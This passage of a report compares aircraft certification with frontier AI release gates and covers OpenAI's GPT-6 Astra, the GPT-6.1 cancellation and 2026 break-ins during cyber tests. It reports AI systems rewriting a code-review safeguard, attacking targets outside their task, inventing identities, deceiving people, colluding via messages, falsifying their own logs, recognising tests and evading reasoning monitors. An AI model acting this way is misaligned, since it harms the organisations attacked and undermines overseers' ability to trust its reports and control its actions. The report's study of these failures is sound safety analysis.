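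Engineers close the gap with analysis and redundancy. They work out how each part can fail, what would follow, and how likely each combination of failures is, using failure rates measured on parts already in service. Suppose the computer that controls the tail fails once every 100,000 hours. By itself, it misses the target by a factor of 10,000. If a second computer can take over, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

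1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

which meets the target. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, so designers give the computers separate power supplies and wiring, and sometimes have different teams program them. Another rule forbids any single failure from being catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate of this kind. A programming error is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur. Regulators instead require more rigorous development where an error could do more harm, from level D up to level A. At level A, engineers must trace every requirement to the code and show that their tests exercise every decision in the code. Nobody has proved that this process keeps errors below one in a billion hours. The best argument for the process is that software developed this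 way has rarely caused a crash.

### What certification contributes to the record

In 2025 IATA counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, with 394 deaths on board. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted 85 accidents but only four fatal ones, with 387 deaths. ICAO covers only scheduled flights, while IATA leaves out most accidents that cause neither a death nor major damage. Most of the deaths in both counts came from one crash in June, when an Air India Boeing 787 lost power after taking off from Ahmedabad. It killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. The investigation was still open in July 2026, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, so it was too early to attribute the crash to the design, the maintenance or the crew.

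Regional accident rates suggest how much safety depends on things other than design. From 2021 to 2025, jets operated by African airlines had 5.37 accidents per million flights, 38 times the rate of 0.14 for those in North Asia. The African figure is based on only about three accidents a year, and older aircraft may explain part of the gap. But most jets in both regions are Boeing and Airbus models that passed the same kind of certification, so training, maintenance and airports must account for much of the difference. In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's operational safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines.

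Airport facilities contributed to 16% of accidents that year, and rigid obstacles near runways probably made some survivable accidents fatal. In the second-deadliest crash, a regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing 64 people on the jet. Air traffic control and the crews are mainly responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and the jet's certificate had little to do with the collision.

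Accident investigation contributes to aviation safety by turning crashes into new rules and procedures, but it works unevenly. IATA found that only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met international treaty obligations, and in Africa the figure was 19%.

Better design also helps. Airbus' *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°* reports that the newest generation of jets, whose computers help keep the aircraft within safe limits, has lower rates of loss-of-control and runway accidents than the previous generation. Airbus has an interest in this result because its aircraft make 79% of the newest generation's flights. If airlines that can afford new jets also train their pilots better, that could explain some of the difference.

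*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes copying aircraft type certification for the most capable AI models. It cites the FAA's process as a success because US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. The regional figures suggest that the process was one of several causes of that record. An AI regulator that copied certification without any equivalent of pilot training or accident investigation would probably have a much worse safety record.

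### The Boeing 737 MAX

A manufacturer that wants to change a certified design substantially can apply for an amended type certificate, as the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* explains. Boeing applied for one in January 2012 for the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967, and received approval in March 2017. Amending a certificate avoids repeating work on parts that have not changed. Boeing also wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training.

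The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS followed fixed rules that engineers had written, and was not AI. In both crashes it followed those rules correctly in response to a false reading.

In the original design, MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both the g-force and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air were high. During testing, Boeing extended it to lower speeds. It could then move the tail by 2.5 degrees, relied on a single sensor, and could activate again after the pilots had countered it.

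Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure rather than a catastrophic one, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and follow an existing procedure. The rules allowed a single fault to cause a major failure, so MCAS could rely on one sensor. They did not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, so the more severe classification would have ruled out the design. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the nose being pushed down, but had not included the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's consent.

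On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed after taking off from Jakarta, killing 189 people. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots of the procedure while Boeing worked on a correction. In December the agency estimated that, without a correction, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the aircraft kept flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later and let it return in November 2020. The corrected MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once per event.

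Boeing employees acting for the FAA had done some of the certification work. The FAA insists that it "has never allowed companies to police themselves" and notes that its own experts took part in flight tests of MCAS. However, an international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the system. There is a good case for delegation, because a maker's engineers know their aircraft better than any regulator, and the FAA's certification service has only about 1,300 specialists for nearly all US civil aircraft. But it leaves the FAA dependent on the maker to tell it what needs scrutiny, much as California depended on Cruise.

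Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Aircraft makers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check assumptions about pilots before it delegates work on critical features, and it approves the employees who act on its behalf. The law also created a panel of 24 experts to review Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 the panel made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA.

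The case is relevant to any product that changes after approval. Boeing's original assessment covered a version of MCAS that had less power over the aircraft than the later one. An AI agent that gains permission to send emails instead of only drafting them has changed in a similar way, because each error can do more harm even if errors are no more frequent.

### Why learned components fit the method badly

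Suppose an aircraft maker wants a camera system that finds the runway and guides the pilot towards it. Nobody can write a complete description of how runways look in rain, at dusk or under patches of snow, so engineers train a neural network on many thousands of pictures.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, write that much of a neural network's specification is implicit in its training pictures, and that reviewers cannot trace its numerical weights back to requirements. They add that the usual test of whether every part of the code has run becomes useless, because almost any picture activates the whole network and one test can score 100%.

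A trained network gives consistent answers to similar inputs. But if the maker trained it only on pictures of European airports, it might mistake a straight desert road for a runway, and reading the code would not reveal this. Adding a second network may not help much, since one trained on the same pictures could make the same mistake.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends concentrating on the system around the network. In one design it describes, a monitor checks the learned component, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if the component breaks a safety rule. The runway system could compare the network's answer with the aircraft's satellite position and a map, then switch off its guidance if they don't match. This protects only against errors that the monitor can detect. Satellite positions can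 also be wrong, and IATA found that reports of faked GPS signals rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025.

### Europe's levels and the 2025 proposal

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed learning assurance as a partial substitute for the missing specification. Under EASA's March 2024 guidance, the maker defines the conditions in which the system will operate and shows that its data represent them. The maker must then show that the trained model performs well enough on data not used in training and remains reliable in all foreseeable conditions.

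EASA also sorts applications by how much authority the AI has. At Level 1, the AI helps a person who makes and carries out the decisions. At Level 2, it can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it acts with little or no human supervision. A camera system that only displays guidance would be Level 1, one that steers while the pilot watches would be Level 2, and a cargo aircraft with no pilot would be Level 3.

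Even a Level 1 display can cause serious harm, because a pilot in fog may follow it into the ground. EASA therefore also restricts machine learning by software level. For now it accepts supervised learning, in which the model learns from labelled examples, only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D. It says it lacks experience and accepted methods for the most critical levels. The table of targets gives another reason for this limit. Simulation and monitored use could plausibly supply 3,000 relevant hours, and perhaps 300,000, but nobody could collect 3 billion.

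In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act leaves aircraft to aviation law, just as it now leaves machinery to machinery law. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that it would initially cap how critical an AI system could be and would not let safety-related systems learn while in service. Makers would train new versions offline, introduce them through a documented change process and monitor their performance. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, and EASA said this would connect the framework to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance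 on Level 3 and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026).

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations. Its position would exclude much of Level 2. EASA's answer is human oversight, though it also warned other regulators that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough (EASA, 2026). The 737 MAX crashes support that warning. Pilots had a procedure for disabling MCAS, but Boeing wrongly assumed they would use it in time.

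### The American approach and the joint standard

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it agreed with Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can presumably check its answers against the original, whereas a runway camera system has no such algorithm for comparison.

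The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on AI in aviation since 2019. Its main standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, would give makers a common way to develop and check learned components. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that an early ballot drew about 1,800 comments and gives June 2026 as the publication target. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

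The first edition will cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. It leaves out human factors, which is where the MAX assessment failed, although the committee is preparing a separate report on them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also has reservations about the draft because it concentrates on how makers develop a model rather than on measurements of the finished model. The FAA has a point, since a team can follow every step of a good process and still produce a network that mistakes roads for runways. If the two regulators do not agree on a common method, makers may have to prove the same component safe twice, with different evidence each time.

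## The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

Aircraft regulators do not yet accept neural networks in the most critical systems, but the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly set their own limits. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is an unusually well-documented example. The company paused training, gave the model its highest danger rating for cybersecurity, added protections and began a staged release on 3 September. It then cancelled the next version because of poor test results, and released the one after that in November. OpenAI set the conditions for going ahead at each stage and judged whether it had met them. Many of those judgements relied on tests, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

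### How a developer's safety framework works

A safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer must do when a model acquires them. Staged release is older than these frameworks. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, because it feared people would misuse the full version. The company published its first framework in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each.

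| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a person with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems with no human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
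| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

A model rated High needs strong security during development to prevent theft. If it is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because it could do serious harm from inside the company.

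OpenAI decides which automated test scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, then runs the tests. Experts can then investigate further. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The group recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

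The group's main task is to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework does not give a figure for what counts as sufficient. It also does not list the model's benefits among the factors the group considers, so the decision is closer to applying a limit on risk than to a benefit-risk determination.

The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to powerful agents that only its own staff will use. It also covers updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability and major changes in how people can use an existing model. OpenAI decides whether an update is large enough for the framework to apply, just as the Ghent company decides whether its new language model is a substantial modification.

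For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified any. OpenAI expected to update the framework before a model reached that level.

### The pause in training

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it secured its training systems. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The company stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet OpenAI's new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's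 Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets out the conditions for resuming work. Staff had to isolate risky work from the internet and run automated monitors that check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. Staff have 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert is false; otherwise, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. The company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August and used smaller runs to look for bad behaviour.

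Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is debatable. Some training of Astra continued in August, while the company was still promising to revise the framework. The new security rules could count as the missing Critical standard, though a stricter reader would object that OpenAI wrote them after the model had arrived, when it had the strongest reason to choose rules the model could meet. The FDA's change control plans avoid this problem by setting the criteria for passing in advance.

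### How OpenAI reached the Critical rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating.

Some of the evidence came from automated tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

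The stronger evidence came from trials in which experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes two. In one, Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser, though experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. In the other, it started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

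Irregular, an outside security company, got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest practical challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. The results may differ because OpenAI let Astra run for many hours with up to 64 helper agents. If so, a capability test shows only what a model can do with a given budget, and an attacker with more time or money could get the model to do more. OpenAI's framework treats any single measurement as a lower bound.

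The definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems, while the expert trials describe two. OpenAI could have defended a rating of High, so it used its discretion cautiously here. It rated Astra High in biology and below High in self-improvement.

### What OpenAI measured before wider use

Astra next had to pass an alignment test before OpenAI's own staff could use it. Alignment here means how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. Internal use was restricted at first, and then Astra became widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

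The system card compares Astra with its predecessor on many tests. The following are among the most relevant to cybersecurity and unauthorised behaviour.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyberattack requests written to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to get around a warning or a denied permission | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55% | 0% |
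| Caused an unauthorised or harmful result in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

For the last row, OpenAI took real tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model continue them in a simulation. A monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Astra encountered a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code and rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception. Allowing for chance, the true reduction in serious flags is probably between 30% and 70%. Astra did worse than its predecessor in one respect, searching more often for passwords and other credentials.

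These are large improvements, but they depend on the choice of test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited using it. In some runs it invented false identities to persuade software developers to accept malicious code. OpenAI's own test found no attacks on planted targets. Both tests concern whether Astra stays within its task, but Astra could have passed or failed a gate that used only one of them, depending on which one was chosen.

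OpenAI published AISI's result and released the model anyway. According to the system card, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to stress that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

### Giving defenders access first

On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted cybersecurity users. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A small group of testers received the strongest cyber functions, and more defenders were to get them later through a version called Daybreak Blue.

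OpenAI argues for this order on the grounds that defenders need to find and repair flaws before attackers discover them. Some defensive work looks just like an attack. For example, a hospital's security team may want to build a working attack on its own software to prove that a flaw is real and needs urgent repair. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But Daybreak Blue completed only 3.5% of a wider set of advanced requests, many of which OpenAI does not intend it to help with.

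These figures show that vetted users can get help that others cannot, but they do not measure how many flaws defenders repaired or how many attacks those repairs prevented. A five-day head start would do little for a hospital that needs 30 days to repair its software after learning of a flaw. Holding back the strongest functions for longer gives defenders more time, but only until attackers find a way past the safeguards or get a similar model from another company.

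OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The monitor for unauthorised behaviour can stop a task in progress, but it runs alongside Astra rather than ahead of it, so a harmful action may occur first. One of OpenAI's developer interfaces lacks this monitor because Astra cannot reason and use tools there at the same time.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 and the release of GPT-6.2

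OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled the release. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) attributes the decision to poor results on alignment tests. The model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. It also failed to tell people about things it had or had not done, according to *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026).

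Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the difficulty was finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". A model that stops at every obstacle is safe but not very useful. OpenAI said it would keep the same base model for later versions and work on the faults.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that OpenAI's gates can stop a release. It came a day before the company's annual developer event, and some users threatened to switch to Anthropic. But the framework has no published pass mark for alignment, so outsiders could not tell how far GPT-6.1 had fallen short or whether another model with the same scores would also be cancelled.

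GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it reached paying ChatGPT users, Codex and outside developers on the same day, alongside a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The release therefore had fewer stages than GPT-6's. But OpenAI did tighten the cyber safeguards, which it said could hinder some security research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026).

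OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This looks like a milder form of one of the faults reported in GPT-6.1. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex make these omissions much rarer, which helps Codex users but not necessarily those who build their own products on the model.

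Two other changes made the results harder to interpret. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, the new Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### Anthropic's delay before training

Anthropic had already limited its Claude Mythos model to approved organisations. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would also delay work at a much earlier stage. It would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually longest phase of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects would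 continue.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make later models more capable. It describes the wait as an experiment. A flawed model that helps build its successor could pass on its faults before anyone notices them, and the wait gives staff some time to look for them. Two weeks is enough to find common faults but may be too short to find rare ones.

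The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, so each day of delay would postpone them by one to two hours. The small effect is plausible because Anthropic's other research and its competitors' work continue.

Whether this makes the delay a failure depends on its purpose. If Anthropic wanted to give governments more time to prepare, two or three days is almost nothing. If it wanted to protect one model from theft and train it more safely, six weeks of extra work could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. The delay works as a gate only if Anthropic would postpone the January start of training if the work were unfinished.

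### The developer as its own judge

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 but should not have been the one to decide. A company earns more if it has the best model on the market, and one that holds back may lose customers to a less careful rival. He wants governments to assess models before release. He also doubts OpenAI's openness because the company took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

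OpenAI's framework offers several protections against biased judgement. The company records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary or report a suspected breach. It publishes the main results for each major release and invites outside testers, some of whose findings on Astra were unfavourable to the company. But OpenAI decides when outside testing is warranted and feasible. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only three days to test Astra.

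In 2026, OpenAI chose the stricter rating for Astra, delayed training and gave up a planned release, which counts in its favour. These decisions show that it does not always give in to commercial pressure. We can infer much less from them about how often it does, because a company has no reason to announce that it nearly held a model back and then changed its mind.

Outside rules are starting to limit this discretion. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit new requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI still bases its decisions on the Preparedness Framework, which it can rewrite.

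### What happens if a rival is less careful

The framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's to avoid a race to the bottom.

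The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. The argument against it is that several companies with the same clause could all lower their safeguards towards those of the least careful one.

An invented example shows when lower safeguards would do harm. Suppose a rival's model stops 80% of attackers and OpenAI's stops 99%. If an attacker tries both, and success with one makes success with the other no more likely, the chance of getting through at least one is

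1 − (0.80 × 0.99) = 21%

If OpenAI lowers its figure to 85%, the chance rises to

1 − (0.80 × 0.85) = 32%

OpenAI would still be more careful than its rival, but attackers would succeed about 50% more often. The clause's condition on overall risk should rule this out. Weaker safeguards would be harmless only if nearly everyone who got past them could have got past the rival's anyway. That would be hard to prove, and OpenAI would again be the judge. Its published case for releasing Astra relies on the strength of the safeguards, not on this clause.

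### Models that recognise tests

AI models may behave better when they recognize a test, so test results may not show how they behave in real use. Models such as Astra write out some of their reasoning before they act, and sometimes write that they are probably in a test. Astra did so in 9.6% of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the real work from which OpenAI took those tasks, the figure was 0.76%. Apollo found much higher rates in its own tests of deception, from 41% to 51% depending on how long Astra reasoned.

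A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose it always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves at a rate r in all other situations, testers will observe a rate of (1 − a) × r, so

r = observed rate / (1 − a)

In one of Apollo's tests, which simulated research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Correcting this rate for runs that Astra recognised as tests makes a large difference only if it recognised nearly all of them. The true rate would be about 0.35%, which is still low, if Astra recognised 51% of the runs as tests, and 17% if it recognised 99%.

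Nobody can directly measure how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without writing that it has. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour, so a lack of written suspicion is also weaker evidence than before that the model hasn't recognised a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time to test it.

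Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's hacking challenges might be simulated, and attacking a simulated target harms nobody. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only when it was correctly sure that the target was simulated. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment testing, replied that Astra's reasoning was uncertain and that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

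To address this problem, OpenAI excluded every simulated coding task in which either model showed signs of awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. OpenAI also checked how realistic the simulation was by asking another model to pick out the real run from each pair. That model wrongly chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. These are good checks, though the first depends on what the models wrote.

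The company's other answer is to rely less on tests. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI research vice-president, told reporters that as models do more by themselves, "we have to be able to trust them more", and that OpenAI had therefore taken particular care to train Astra to stay within users' intentions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company needed better ways to monitor models, for instance by examining their internal activity as well as their written reasoning. OpenAI also promised not to let monitoring weaken beyond a certain limit without new evidence of alignment. It did not say what the limit was, so nobody outside the company can check whether GPT-6.2 came closer to it.

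Staging could help here, because limited use involves real work. If the simulation is accurate, 100,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's staff should produce about 63 serious flags. A count of 300 would strongly suggest that Astra behaves differently on real work. OpenAI already monitors this work and could compare the counts before it releases a model to anyone else, but its launch documents for Astra do not make release depend on the result.

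## The 2026 break-ins during testing and the value of several layers

Testing a model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a cybersecurity test. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during similar tests. A certificate required only at release would have come too late to prevent these break-ins. Anthropic had relaxed or left out most of its available precautions because it wrongly assumed that the tests were cut off from the internet, and nothing else stopped the models.

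### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Developers often measure how well a model can hack by hiding a piece of secret text, called a flag, on a target computer and asking the model to retrieve it. On 8 July OpenAI began a test of this kind with tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, including at least one internal model. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment.

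METR, which evaluates AI models, described the test in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research. The test's designers had not realised that some of the tasks were impossible. Many of the agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments.

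On 11 July the agents began to attack Hugging Face, and about 700 took part. Some recognised that this was outside their task and joined in anyway. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. They had already worked out the flags, but believed the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They wanted to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built.

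The agents also researched how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries, all on a small scale. Even a few false entries are a concern because monitors and investigators depend on those records.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had so many transcripts, about 1,300, that they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page account the same day. METR did not check that account, so its report is good evidence of what the agents did and wrote, but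 much weaker evidence of how well OpenAI responded.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and it stopped all cybersecurity tests that same day after finding signs of trouble. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In August it found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed.

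Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra, built all four tests. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
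| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security firm's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Checked, drew the wrong conclusion, then stopped when it realised its mistake |

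The two organisations Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic took about seven months to find the Opus 4.6 case, which dated from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been misinformed. Anthropic revised this view in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same computer output without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted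 evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the consequences.

The internal model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it first appeared. In most reruns, it carried on with the attack.

### Harm that comes before release

Anthropic's four cases arose in tests that the company runs before release, so an authority that examined only finished products would have had no power over them. Approval regulation could have covered them if it applied from the start of development. A rule setting conditions for dangerous tests to begin could also have covered them. Anthropic now sets such conditions itself for outside partners, who must meet them before running an unreleased model without its cyber safeguards.

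A stricter release certificate could increase this danger. An examiner who wants proof of what a model can do will ask for realistic attacks, long runs and few safeguards, which are the conditions in which these incidents happened. Whoever requires the tests also needs rules for running them safely.

Having a public body run the tests does not remove the problem. The UK's AISI reported in August that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. The model was again Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but this time the testers had given it internet access on purpose. AISI paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

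Release gates are still worth having, since a flaw in a public product can affect far more people than a flaw in a model still being tested. But they should be based on better evidence than these models' tests provided. Anthropic says its checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, so a certifier relying on the same checks would have missed it too.

### Slices of cheese

Defence in depth means using several protective layers so that one failure does not lead to harm. A nuclear power station, for example, needs reliable equipment, instruments that detect trouble, and a plan for emergencies.

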